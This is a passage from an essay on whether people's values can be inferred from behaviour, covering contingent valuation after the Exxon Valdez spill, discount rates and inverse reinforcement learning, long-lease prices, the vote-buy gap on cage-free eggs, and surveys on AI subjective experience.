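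The point about surveys is weak. In Larson's model the person cannot affect *z*, so she has no reason to spend time on it. If the woman in the example had a vote that might save the forest, and her *k* were 0.2, she would probably spend a few minutes voting. Her concern left no trace earlier because she had no choice to make about the forest. But Larson's broader point seems right. Once time, donations and votes count as behavior, probably few real concerns leave no trace.

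Donations and memberships may still reveal little about how strongly people care about nature they never visit. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, notes that decisions to join or fund environmental organizations reflect the opinions of only a small part of the population. Someone who cares may also give nothing because she hopes that others will pay. Votes avoid some of these problems and can differ sharply from purchases, as they do on the treatment of farm animals. But Carson (2012) points out in *Contingent Valuation* that the United States has no national ballot measures on such questions and that state and local ones are infrequent.

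Larson proposed two replacements for weak complementarity. The first, weak neutrality, considers a person facing prices so high that she gives up everything connected with using the place. It assumes that the state of nature then affects her remaining purchases only by making her feel richer or poorer. If a forest's recovery changes those purchases as much as a $20 raise would, the recovery is worth $20 to her. The second, implicit separability, assumes that people first divide their budgets among broad groups of goods and then choose within each group. If nature belongs to one of the groups, this assumption limits how spending on the other groups can respond to changes in nature, so the analyst can again solve for the value.

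Weak neutrality works only if purchases respond to nature. The woman in the example buys ten loaves and five bags whatever happens to the forest, so the formula gives zero for any *k*. Larson also acknowledged that non-use value is essentially unconstrained until the analyst adds an assumption, so purchase data could produce any figure that a survey could. He considered this an advantage because economists could compare the two methods. But purchase data could confirm a survey's figure only to the extent that there was independent reason to believe the assumption.

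His suggestion about studying visitors is more promising. An angler's trips to the upper Sacramento River in California and his answers to questions reveal something about how much he cares about the river. An economist could use this to estimate the river's non-use value to someone in San Diego who has the same preferences but lives too far away to fish there. But it is hard to find out whether their preferences are the same, since anglers may care more about rivers than other people do.

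### Asking people directly

Most economists who want to measure non-use value ask people about it. In a contingent valuation survey, they describe a change in nature, such as the protection of a bay, and ask respondents what they would pay for it or whether they would vote for it at a stated cost.

The best-known example followed the wreck of the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska, in March 1989. Carson cites an estimate that the direct loss from canceled recreation there was only $4 million. But the spill had upset millions of people who would never go to Alaska, and the state government paid for a survey to measure their loss.

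*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) reports a survey of a random sample of households across the United States. Interviewers visited the households and questioned 1,043 people for about 40 minutes each. They described the damage from the spill and a program of escort ships that would prevent another like it. They then asked each person whether he or she would vote for the program if it cost the household a certain amount in a one-time tax. The share in favor was 67% at $10, 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120.

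They used these answers and a follow-up question at a different price to estimate that the median household would pay about $30. They multiplied this by the number of English-speaking households to get $2.8 billion, which was 700 times the estimate for lost recreation, so an analyst who looked only at visitors would have missed nearly all of this value.

Several results suggest that respondents were thinking about the program they were voting on. Support fell as the price rose, and people who doubted that the ships would work were willing to pay less. Repeating the national survey two years later gave almost identical estimates. But the total depended heavily on how the researchers summarized the answers. Using a cautious estimate of the mean instead of the median raised it to $4.87 billion, and fitting a curve to the answers raised it to $7.19 billion.

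Exxon had spent more than $2 billion on response and restoration, and it settled with the state and federal governments for another $1 billion. Because it settled, no court had to decide whether the survey was reliable.

### The Arrow–Solow panel

Both sides of the argument that followed had a lot of money at stake. Alaska had paid for the survey, and Exxon sponsored a conference volume that criticized the method. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys could be reliable.

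In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) accepted that non-use losses are a meaningful part of the damage. They wrote that the "faintness of the behavioral trail" made a well-designed survey necessary, but found serious problems with existing surveys.

One criticism of surveys on the value of nature was that answers sometimes ignored scale. In one study, researchers asked people what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. The average was about the same for saving 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Critics inferred that respondents were valuing the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, which would be much the same for any number of birds.

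The panel was also concerned that people overstate what they would pay when they don't actually have to pay. In a Montana experiment, researchers asked one group whether they would donate to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawn, and asked a similar group for real donations. More people agreed to the hypothetical donation, but among those who agreed, the amounts were similar in both groups. A reanalysis of another study found that survey answers sometimes overestimated demand even for strawberries, by as much as 50%.

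Arrow and colleagues concluded that a survey could still be reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point if it followed strict guidelines. They said interviewers should preferably meet respondents in person, ask for a yes-or-no vote on a stated cost, and remind them of their budgets and of similar places that remain undamaged. Researchers should choose the more conservative option when unsure about the design, and show that answers vary adequately with the scale of the damage. They added that researchers usually cannot check a non-use value against outside evidence.

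### The defense of surveys

Carson, who led the Alaska study, argues that the bird result came from a badly designed survey. The survey described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so respondents may reasonably have considered all three losses small. When Hanemann repeated the study in the same shopping mall with losses of 1% and 10%, people said they would pay considerably more to prevent the larger one.

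Carson also found 30 tests in which separate groups valued different amounts of the same good and their answers did vary with the amount. In two large surveys, one about chemical deposits off Los Angeles and the other about a conservation zone in Australia, people said they would pay almost twice as much for the larger benefit. These results refute the claim that survey answers are always insensitive to scale, but they don't show that the answers change by the right amount. Economists have continued to argue about how much change is enough, as Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) do in *On the adequacy of scope test results*.

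One review that Carson cites found a median ratio of 1.35 between hypothetical and real payments. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, puts the ratio at two. It finds that precautions such as warning respondents about overstatement, or adjusting for how certain they are, reduce the error significantly but work less well for public goods, which include a distant wilderness, than for private ones.

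Carson doubts that experiments with purely hypothetical payments are relevant to good surveys, which persuade respondents that their answers may affect policy and that they would really have to pay. He reports that across 616 comparisons from 83 studies, survey estimates averaged 0.89 times the estimates from behavior, such as how far people travel to a lake. This is reassuring about surveys in general, but researchers can make the comparison only where behavior reveals the value, so it doesn't directly check survey estimates of values that choices don't reveal.

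### Whether there is an answer to find

Hausman (2012), in another article titled *Contingent Valuation* in the same journal issue as Carson's, called the method hopeless. He believes many respondents have no stable preference about the subject and are "inventing their answers on the fly". Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, replied that his review of the evidence was selective and that the debate was still open.

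Boudreaux (1999), in *Talk is cheap*, accepts that existence values are real but thinks that measurements of them are unavoidably spurious and that the law should ignore them. Carson responds to proposals like this by arguing that leaving a value out of the calculation amounts to setting it to zero, which is unlikely to be right for something the public cares about.

Carson is right about zero, but Hausman's objection would be harder for value learning to overcome. If people have a definite concern that their purchases don't reveal, a better question or a real vote might reveal it. If they make up an amount when someone asks, a predictor could learn what they say in each version of a survey without learning any underlying value, because there may not be one. Answers in the Alaska study were stable over two years, which suggests that they are not arbitrary, although a stable warm glow could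 produce the same result.

Even when people have a definite value, a survey may measure it only roughly. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) describe the yes-or-no vote at a single price as the accepted gold standard in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, but each answer shows only whether a person's value is above or below that price. They reanalyzed 120 data sets from 51 articles. In 22% of the comparisons between prices, support failed to fall as it should when the price rose. If many people still say yes at the highest price, the survey doesn't show how much more they would pay, so the estimate depends on what the statistical model assumes about them. A method that counts nobody as willing to pay more than the highest price gave an average of 332 across the data sets, which mix currencies, while two methods that extrapolate beyond that price gave averages above 1,000.

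## Concern for the distant future

Estimates of how much people care about the distant future depend heavily on assumptions about delays far longer than those in everyday choices. Survey estimates that extrapolate beyond the highest price in the survey also depend heavily on assumptions.

### How a small difference grows

Economists usually use a discount rate to describe how much weight someone gives later benefits. At a rate *r*, a benefit in *t* years has e^(−*rt*) times the weight of the same benefit today. The table shows the weights at 1% and 3% a year, and under a hyperbolic rule, 1/(1 + 0.03*t*), which falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly.

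| Rule | Weight after 1 year | After 30 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.990 | 0.741 | 0.135 |
| 3% a year | 0.970 | 0.407 | 0.0025 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.971 | 0.526 | 0.143 |

The weights at discount rates of 1% and 3% differ by about 2% after one year and by a factor of 55 after 200 years. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now to prevent $20 billion of damage in 2226. Preventing the damage is worth $2.7 billion today at 1%, but $50 million at 3%.

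Everyday choices barely distinguish an annual discount rate of 1% from one of 3%. If someone can have $100 today or $101 in a month, the later payment is worth $100.92 to her at 1% and $100.75 at 3%. If each extra dollar of value makes her about 2.5 percentage points more likely to wait, the two rates give predictions 0.4 points apart, and a predictor that uses the right rate gains only about 0.00004 nats per choice over one that uses the other.

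People make many choices of this kind, so a large dataset could still separate 1% from 3%. Separating 3% from the hyperbolic rule would be much harder. Their weights differ by less than 0.001 after one year, but after 200 years the hyperbolic weight is 58 times as large. Choices about next month and next year show only how the curve starts. The weight a man gives to his own pension in 30 years also may reveal nothing about the weight he gives to strangers in 200 years.

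### Impatience or a low payoff

Even the near-term discount rate is hard to infer from choices. Suppose a gardener decides each autumn whether to plant bulbs that flower in spring. Planting takes 4 units of effort, and the flowers are worth *v* to him when they come up. His discount factor, β, is the weight he gives in autumn to what happens in spring, so planting is worth β*v* − 4 to him when he decides.

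A man who decides each autumn whether to plant flowers might be patient and like flowers mildly (β = 0.9, *v* = 5), or impatient and love them (β = 0.45, *v* = 10). In both cases planting is worth 0.5 to him, and under the standard model of noisy choice he plants in about 62% of autumns. Observing more of his choices therefore would not show which account is right.

The difference matters once the delay changes. If the only bulbs available take two seasons to flower, the patient gardener plants them 51% of the time, because they are worth 0.81 × 5 − 4 = 0.05 to him. The impatient one plants them only 12% of the time.

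The economist John Rust proved in 1994 that choices alone do not identify the discount factor in a general class of models like this one, where people make a series of decisions with later consequences. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly how much such data leave undetermined. For any discount factor from zero up to but not including one, some set of payoffs reproduces the observed choices perfectly. This is true even if the analyst has unlimited data and already knows the distribution of the random part of people's choices.

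Researchers often deal with this by fixing the discount factor at a plausible value, such as 0.95 a year. That may be harmless in a study of how people choose phone plans, but it gives an outcome 200 years away a weight of 0.000035.

### What extra assumptions can do

An analyst can learn more from a change that affects future payoffs but not present ones. Suppose a neighbor promises the gardener a gift in spring, worth 1 unit to him, if he plants. The patient gardener would then plant 80% of the time and the impatient one 72%. Economists have used changes like this in real markets, such as a change in a textbook's expected resale price, which affects what a student will get for the book later but not how useful it is now.

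Many researchers assumed that one change affecting only future payoffs was enough to determine the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, proved that this is not generally true. Assuming that a change affects only future payoffs gives an equation whose only unknown is the discount factor. Excluding values very close to one, the equation has a finite number of solutions, but sometimes more than one.

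A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose a change gives someone 1 unit next year and takes 1 unit away the year after. If β is her discount factor, the change is worth β − β² to her now. If we infer from her behavior that it is worth 0.24, β could be 0.4 or 0.6. Abbring and Daljord also found that only one discount factor fits when people decide when to stop doing something for good, or can return to a fresh start, as when a bus company replaces an engine. Combining several changes can also help, because the true discount factor has to satisfy the equation for each change.

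Modeling people who are especially impatient about the present takes more than one discount factor. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found that data of this kind usually identify these factors but that estimating them precisely is hard. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) uses assumptions about the shape of the payoffs instead.

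These methods work for delays that people experience. To measure concern for people in 2226 the same way, an analyst would need many choices between options that differed only in how well those people would live, and the choosers would have to know this.

### A slightly wrong discount rate

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes a discount factor and then infers the rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what happens if the assumed factor is slightly wrong.

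In a version of their example, a woman can go home, which is worth 0, or do a task with a reward of −1 when she starts and 2 when she finishes a year later. Her discount factor is 0.99, so the task is worth −1 + 0.99 × 2 = 0.98 to her. A learning algorithm that assumes a factor of 0.97 searches for a pair of rewards, one for starting and one for finishing, that also makes the task worth 0.98. Many pairs do, including 96.04 for starting and −98 for finishing, because 96.04 − 0.97 × 98 = 0.98.

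These rewards predict her choices perfectly as long as the algorithm keeps the wrong discount factor. At her true factor, they make the task worth 96.04 − 0.99 × 98 = −0.98, so an assistant that used them with that factor would send her home. Rewards like these could also mislead an assistant in a new environment.

Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means both rank every way of behaving in the same order, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 means the rankings are roughly unrelated. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the algorithm cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

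This is a worst-case result, and rewards of 96.04 and −98 are implausible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the algorithm to plausible rewards might avoid the problem, provided the true rewards are among them. If the algorithm in the example were given the fact that starting the task has a reward of −1, it would infer a payoff of 2.04, which is almost right. But that information would help much less with a long delay. If the payoff came after 200 years and she made the same choices, the algorithm would overestimate it by a factor of about 59.

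The problem gets harder if people discount hyperbolically, as much research in psychology and economics suggests they do. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who buys a gym membership, planning to exercise and benefit from it later. The three steps have rewards of −1, −16 and 30. With discount weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she buys the membership. But when it is time to exercise, doing so is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. Skalse and Abate proved that an observer generally cannot learn enough about such a person's rewards from her behavior alone to determine which policy is best for her.

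### Bequests and climate votes

People do leave some evidence of concern for the future, but other motives could explain most of it.

A retired teacher who dies with $200,000 in the bank may have wanted her children to have it, or she may have kept it in case she lived to 100 or needed nursing care. A model in which people save only for themselves could predict many estates about as well as one in which they care about their heirs. Gifts she made while healthy would be better evidence of concern for her heirs. But even a generous bequest usually goes to people the giver knows, so it reveals little about concern for strangers in 2226.

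Votes for climate policies and donations to climate charities can express concern for strangers in the distant future. But a voter may support a carbon tax because she wants cleaner air next year, worries about her own children, or follows her party. Opposition is just as ambiguous, since many opponents of a climate policy doubt that it will work.

### The price of a very long lease

Housing markets provide the clearest evidence of how people value payments more than a century away. In England and Wales, some buyers of flats get a freehold, which lasts forever, and others get a lease, which may have 80 or 900 years left. When a lease runs out, the flat goes back to the freeholder. The difference in price between a freehold and a lease on an otherwise identical flat is what buyers pay today for all the rent after the lease ends.

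*Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2015) estimates this difference from almost 1.4 million sales of flats between 2004 and 2013. In the paper's simplest model, a lease with *T* years left sells for a fraction e^(−(*r* − *g*)*T*) less than a freehold, where *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the growth rate of rents. The last column of the table applies that formula to the midpoint of each range, assuming rents grow 0.7% a year.

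| Years left on the lease | Price below freehold | Implied discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80–99 | 16% | 2.7% |
| 100–124 | 10% | 2.8% |
| 125–149 | 8% | 2.5% |
| 150–300 | 3% | 2.3% |
| 700 or more | none | – |

These rough figures are close to Giglio and colleagues' estimate that households discount payments more than 100 years away at less than 2.6% a year. The average return on housing is much higher. At a rate of 6.5%, a 100-year lease would sell for only 0.3% less than a freehold.

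They tested other explanations. Similar flats rented for the same amount however long their leases were, which suggests that flats on short leases were not worse. Flats on short leases did not take consistently longer to sell, and leaseholders had about the same incomes as freeholders. Leases with more than 700 years left sold for the same price as freeholds, so buyers were not paying extra just to own a freehold. In Singapore, which has very different housing laws, leases with 96 to 100 years left sold for about 12% less.

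The price difference between freeholds and long leases is good evidence of the market value of distant rents, but weak evidence of concern for people who will live in the distant future. Suppose a freehold costs £300,000 and a 100-year lease on the same flat costs £270,000. A buyer who plans to move in ten years and doesn't care about future generations may still pay the extra £30,000 because she expects the next buyer to pay extra too. Each later buyer can reason the same way, until one is alive to collect the rent after the 100 years end. A model could therefore predict prices equally well whether it attributed the difference to resale value or to concern for future generations.

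### Doubting that one can help

People who do nothing for the distant future may not care about it, or they may doubt that they can affect it. A woman who declines to support a project meant to save lives in 2226 may value those lives as much as lives today but think the project has one chance in 1,000 of working. Or she may be sure it would work but give those lives a thousandth of the weight she gives lives today. If she decides by multiplying the weight by the chance, she makes the same choice in both cases.

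The two accounts imply different instructions for an AI that could carry out the project reliably. If she doubted the project would work, she would want the AI to go ahead at up to 1,000 times the cost she would accept herself. If she gave the people little weight, she would want the AI to keep to her own limit, however reliable it was.

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these explanations in six studies with 5,095 Americans. In one study, participants chose between saving one person today for certain and possibly saving ten people in 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years. The stated chance of saving the ten ranged from 0% to 100%. Participants were more willing to choose the ten as that chance rose, but they required a higher chance the further in the future those people lived.

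Someone who switches at 75% treats 7.5 expected lives in the future as equal to one life today. She may give a future life about 13% of the weight of a present one, or she may dislike gambling with lives. A later study therefore made saving the present life uncertain as well. People still tolerated more uncertainty when saving present lives than future ones, so dislike of gambling does not seem to be the whole explanation. However, some participants may not have believed the stated chances, since it is hard to imagine being certain about anything 100,000 years from now.

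The later experiments suggest that people's doubts about whether they can help reduce their concern, more than a lack of concern leads them to doubt as an excuse. This makes behavior even harder to interpret, because a person may become more concerned when she learns that she can help.

Surveys on real policies also find that doubt matters. In *How much do we value future generations*, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues surveyed people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China. Most said they cared about future generations, but some of them opposed policies to reduce global warming or national debt. Their later article, *Governing for Future Generations* (2021), links attitudes toward these policies to trust in politics. *Trust more important than cost in climate policy* (Uppsala University, 2025) describes a newer survey of more than 6,000 people in four European countries. People with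 low political trust tended to overestimate what climate policies cost and were especially opposed to taxes. A predictor could learn that distrustful people vote against carbon taxes without learning how much they care about the people who will be alive in 2226.

### What people say about future generations

Researchers can also ask people directly. For *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (2025), Law, Young and Syropoulos asked about 500 Americans which of the next 50 generations, each lasting 25 years, deserved any moral concern. On average, concern fell to zero at the 28th generation, about 700 years from now. Respondents thought that society should keep 17 generations in mind when making collective decisions and that elected officials should consider 16 when making laws. A separate group, asked to guess the average American's responses, underestimated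 all three answers, at 21, 13 and 13 generations.

People differ widely around these averages. The 28-generation figure had a standard deviation of 21 generations, on a scale that stopped at 50. In eight studies with 6,866 participants, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) found that roughly 20% expressed concern for all possible future generations. A model that learned only the average would be wrong about most individuals.

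Counting generations also shows how far concern extends but not how strong it is. Someone who would give up a cent for the 28th generation and someone who would give up $1,000 can both say that generation deserves some concern.

A Swedish experiment measured the strength of this concern more directly. In *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024) asked 1,615 adults to divide imaginary resources among people living today, in 2100, in 2300 and in 2500. On average, participants gave less to each later generation. The best-fitting discounting rule explained less than half of the variation in the answers, so people evidently disagreed a lot. Those who gave more to distant generations also supported costly climate policies more strongly, even after the researchers accounted for age, income and education. This suggests that the concern affects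 political opinions.

But the exercise also changed those opinions. Half the participants, chosen at random, read an estimate of how many descendants they would have and then did the exercise before answering the policy questions. Their support was about 0.4 points higher on a ten-point scale than the other half's. In contrast, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter from the future, which for some parents appeared to come from their own child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations to an environmental charity. The letters may have changed the parents' feelings only briefly. If they did change what the parents valued, representing that change would not have helped a model predict their donations.

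How many people express concern for future generations can depend on how a survey asks about it. In 2024, *Responsibility to future generations* reported that people in 34 countries were concerned about future generations even if that meant some sacrifice in the present, and that this concern had almost no relationship to political ideology, age or gender. But in older European surveys that measured the same concern in different ways, the share of people who expressed it ranged from 25% to 79%.

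### Markets or ethics

Governments need a discount rate to decide how much to spend on preventing climate change, and economists disagree about where it should come from. The British economist Nicholas Stern argued for immediate action in a 2006 report, using a rate of about 1.4%. The American economist William Nordhaus replied that the rate should be consistent with markets, where the private return to capital is 4–6%. At a rate of 1.4%, it is worth spending up to $61 billion today to prevent $1 trillion of damage in 2226, but at 5% it is worth spending only up to $45 million.

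Both of them worked with the same formula:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption, η is how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer, and δ is how much less someone's welfare counts for each year later she lives. Stern set δ at 0.1%, solely to account for the chance that humanity dies out. He argued that people who are impatient about their own lives still have an ethical duty to care about future generations, and that being born later does not make someone's suffering matter less. Nordhaus chose parameter values that reproduce the returns people actually get.

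One argument for using market rates is practical. Money invested at 5%, compounded continuously, grows about 22,000-fold in 200 years, so a climate project that returns 1.4% could leave future people poorer than ordinary investments would, provided someone keeps the money invested and passes it on to them. Another argument is democratic, since a government that uses a much lower rate overrides its citizens' preferences. Critics of very low rates add that there could be so many future people that small benefits to them would justify almost any sacrifice now.

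People in 2226 cannot trade in today's markets, which is the case for using ethics rather than interest rates to decide how much their welfare should count. Interest rates depend on how living people trade off their own consumption at different times, not on how much they owe to others. Even if most people cared little about the distant future, that would not show they were right.

Market rates also do not reveal δ. If consumption grows at 2% a year, a market rate of 5% fits both δ = 1% with η = 2 and δ = 3% with η = 1. Over 200 years, discounting at those two values of δ gives results that differ by a factor of 55, the same as for the rates in the first table.

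Ordinary returns also don't settle the rate for distant payments. The US Office of Management and Budget has recommended trying rates from 1% to 7% for policies that affect later generations, because "for extremely long time periods no comparable private rates exist". Giglio and colleagues offered their lease prices as the missing evidence, and their 2.6% falls between Stern's and Nordhaus's rates. They point out that Nordhaus's 4–6% comes from assets that pay an income forever, starting now, so it is not direct evidence about payments a century away. In a later paper, *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues argue for an even lower rate, no higher than the rate on a risk-free asset, for investments that protect against climate disasters.

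Better data on leases would help economists who accept Nordhaus's approach of inferring the discount rate from people's behavior. The data would not refute Stern, because he never claimed that people behave as though δ were 0.1%. A developer who takes an AI's discount rate from a model of human behavior has chosen Nordhaus's approach, even if she didn't mean to.

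## Concern for animals and other unfamiliar beings

Few everyday choices visibly affect people who will live in 2226, but almost every week shoppers make choices that affect hens. Evidence about how people treat hens is plentiful but conflicting, because many people vote against cages and then buy eggs from caged hens.

### Votes and purchases

In 2008, about 63% of California's voters backed Proposition 2, which restricted the close confinement of farm animals. At the time, 90–95% of the eggs Californians bought came from small cages, according to the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk in *Why don't people vote like they shop?*. Massachusetts voters approved a similar measure in 2016. In 2018, 61% of California's voters backed Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. *Proposition 12 Is the Animal Welfare Law With Nine Lives* (Millstein, 2026) describes how that law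 has since survived challenges from Congress, the Trump administration and the pork industry.

Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, matched the 2018 results to store sales in 18,837 voting precincts. In the average precinct, 62% voted for the ban, but only 15% of the eggs sold were cage-free. Cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more a dozen. The pattern also appears outside animal welfare. In 1976, Michigan voters backed compulsory deposits on drink containers by 64% to 36%. At the time, returnable containers made up less than 15% of beer purchases and less than 25% of soft drink purchases.

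A model trained on both voting and shopping records could easily predict either behavior without needing to estimate how much anyone cares about hens. It would learn that Californians vote for the cage ban about 60% of the time and pick caged eggs about 85% of the time, and it could refine both figures with local prices and party registration.

Vukina and colleagues' economic model shows how much this leaves open. Write λ for how much it bothers someone, in dollars, that a dozen eggs came from caged hens, whoever buys them. If she switches to cage-free eggs, she pays the extra price and prevents one such purchase. A ban costs her the same amount but also stops the *N* other people who buy caged eggs. So she

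- buys cage-free eggs if λ is more than the extra price
- votes for the ban if λ is more than the extra price divided by (1 + *N*).

If cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more a dozen and there are a million other buyers, a shopper has to value the hens' welfare at $1.37 a dozen to buy cage-free, but only at about a seven-thousandth of a cent a dozen to vote for a ban on caged eggs. Anyone between those two values buys caged eggs and votes to ban them. A woman who values the hens' welfare at one cent a dozen would therefore have the same shopping and voting records as one who values it at $1.30.

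The difference would matter to an AI that did their shopping. If cage-free eggs went on sale for only 20 cents more than caged ones, the first woman would rather save the 20 cents, and the second would want the cage-free eggs.

Vukina and colleagues assume that some people don't care at all and that concern is spread evenly among the rest. On that assumption, the concern of people between the two thresholds averages about 69 cents a dozen. But the votes and purchases would be the same if each of these people's concern were worth one cent a dozen, or if each person's were worth $1.30.

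Price changes can narrow the range. If the extra price falls to 50 cents, people willing to pay more than that should switch, and a predictor could learn how many do. The precinct data fit this idea, since the gap between votes and purchases was wider where cage-free eggs cost relatively more. But a predictor can't use prices to distinguish among people who would pay less than the smallest extra price shops charge. Some people also buy cage-free eggs because they think the eggs are healthier, so a purchase doesn't always show concern for hens.

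### Why people vote and shop differently

In 2015, Lusk asked respondents in a food survey why so many Californians had voted to ban caged eggs, which most of them bought. Nearly half had no clear answer. Among those who did, 59% thought that shoppers didn't know they were buying caged eggs, 29% mentioned price, and 17% thought that people follow their conscience when they vote and their own interests when they shop. Others suggested that shops didn't stock enough cage-free eggs. Hardly anyone mentioned free-riding, the explanation in Vukina and colleagues' model, in which a shopper bears the whole cost of switching but changes very little alone.

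These were guesses about other people. *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) tested several explanations with real food and real money. Participants first chose among a cookie made with caged eggs, a more expensive cookie made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, and nothing. They then voted in groups on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

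In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, Lusk reports that about 80% of the people who chose a caged-egg snack then voted to ban it. The gap between how people vote and how they shop therefore can't exist only because voters and egg buyers are different people.

Ignorance explains part of the gap between votes and purchases. But even when the experimenters made it clear which eggs each cookie contained, the share of votes for the ban was 15–20 percentage points higher than the share of purchases that were cage-free.

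The evidence for the free-riding explanation was weaker. If people vote for a ban because it changes many purchases at once, the gap should be wider in larger groups. Vukina and colleagues could not test this prediction in California, because the whole state voted as one group. When participants voted in groups of about five or about fifty, the gap was wider in the small groups. This result is a problem for calculating λ from votes, since the voting threshold depends on group size.

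The remaining possibility is that people have different preferences when they shop and when they vote. If so, a predictor could learn both sets, but its accuracy would not show which set an AI should follow. A vote for a ban also doesn't mean that the voter will pay for it. Depending on the version of the experiment, 22–43% of those who had bought a cookie before the ban bought nothing after it.

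### Measures of moral concern

Psychologists have tried to measure concern for other beings more directly. *Moral expansiveness* (2016) tests the Moral Expansiveness Scale, on which people indicate how far their moral concern extends to entities ranging from family members to villains and animals. Earlier studies had measured only whether people placed each entity inside or outside their moral circle. Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018) validated a shorter version of the scale in *Moral expansiveness short form*.

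People with higher scores were more willing to put humanitarian and environmental concerns ahead of their own and their country's interests, and to give up their lives to save others, including animals and plants. They also volunteered more. The scale predicted these things better than established measures could alone.

However, most of these outcomes are things people said they would do, and someone who volunteers at a food bank may still buy caged eggs. In later research on environmental activism, people with wider moral circles were more likely to be activists, but not more likely to sign a proposed climate bill. The scale, like the survey that counted future generations, doesn't measure how much people would give up.

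Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) puts American donations to environmental and animal causes at $24.57 billion, or about 4% of the total. The share for animals alone must be smaller. The totals include gifts from foundations and companies as well as individuals.

People may care a lot about animals even if they give animal charities only a small share of their donations. Suppose a woman has $500 to give and thinks a dollar does slightly more good at a food bank than at a charity for hens. She may give all $500 to the food bank, just as a woman who doesn't care about hens at all would.

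### Caring little, or having few ways to help

This evidence may mean that people care little about farm animals. The average Californian eats about 300 eggs a year, roughly what one hen lays. Cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more a dozen, so a shopper could have bought only cage-free eggs for about $34 extra a year and, if farms respond to demand, kept about one hen out of a cage. Most shoppers did not. Vukina and colleagues also cite research in which people offered more for cage-free eggs in experiments than store sales suggest they would pay, although experiments and sales agreed for organic eggs. This may mean that people exaggerate their concern for animals when they know researchers are watching.

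The other reading is that people have rarely had an easy and effective way to act. Someone who switches to cage-free eggs has to notice the label, find a shop that stocks them and pay more every week, and the switch affects only about one hen. Voting on a hen welfare measure takes a few minutes and could affect every hen that supplies the state. Most California voters supported such a measure when they had the chance.

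Faunalytics reports in *The Effect Of Proposition 2 On The Demand For Eggs In California* that before the 2008 vote, demand for higher-welfare eggs rose in San Francisco and Oakland while demand for other eggs fell. Demand did not change in areas outside the state's campaign. People may have already cared about hens but not thought about them while shopping, or the campaign may have made them care.

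For hens, both readings seem partly right. To most people who buy caged eggs, cage-free eggs aren't worth an extra $1.37 a dozen, at least given what they know and think about in the shop. That sets an upper limit on their concern, but it doesn't show that they don't care at all. The vote suggests that many care at least slightly, but it is weak evidence that they care a lot, because voting required so little of them.

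### AI systems and insects

Researchers have much less behavior to study for AI systems that might be conscious. For example, no company charges extra for a chatbot that is treated well. People do make choices that affect insects, but these are hard to interpret. A man who swats a mosquito may think it feels nothing, or he may think it suffers and still prefer not to be bitten.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. They defined subjective experience as having a first-person point of view, with perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. The median member of the public put the chance that some AI system already had it at 5%, rising to 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. The researchers' medians were 1%,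 25% and 70%.

Members of the public surveyed required a median of 67% confidence before giving an AI system some moral consideration. So a person who ignores a chatbot's complaint may care a great deal about conscious beings but doubt that the chatbot is one. Her treatment of chatbots today would not show how she would want people to treat an AI system she believed could suffer.

Doubt about whether AI systems have subjective experience does not fully explain the low support for protecting them. When the survey asked about AI systems that do have subjective experience, support for protecting their welfare was still much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. More respondents agreed than disagreed that people should respect such systems, protect them by law and care for them as they would for pets. Support for civil and political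 rights, such as voting, was much lower.

Answers also depended on the question. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience, but only 31% agreed with a government ban. An earlier survey about AI sentience found majority support for such restrictions. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reviews research in which people expressed more concern for AI systems when descriptions emphasized that the systems were humanlike, autonomous or able to have experiences.

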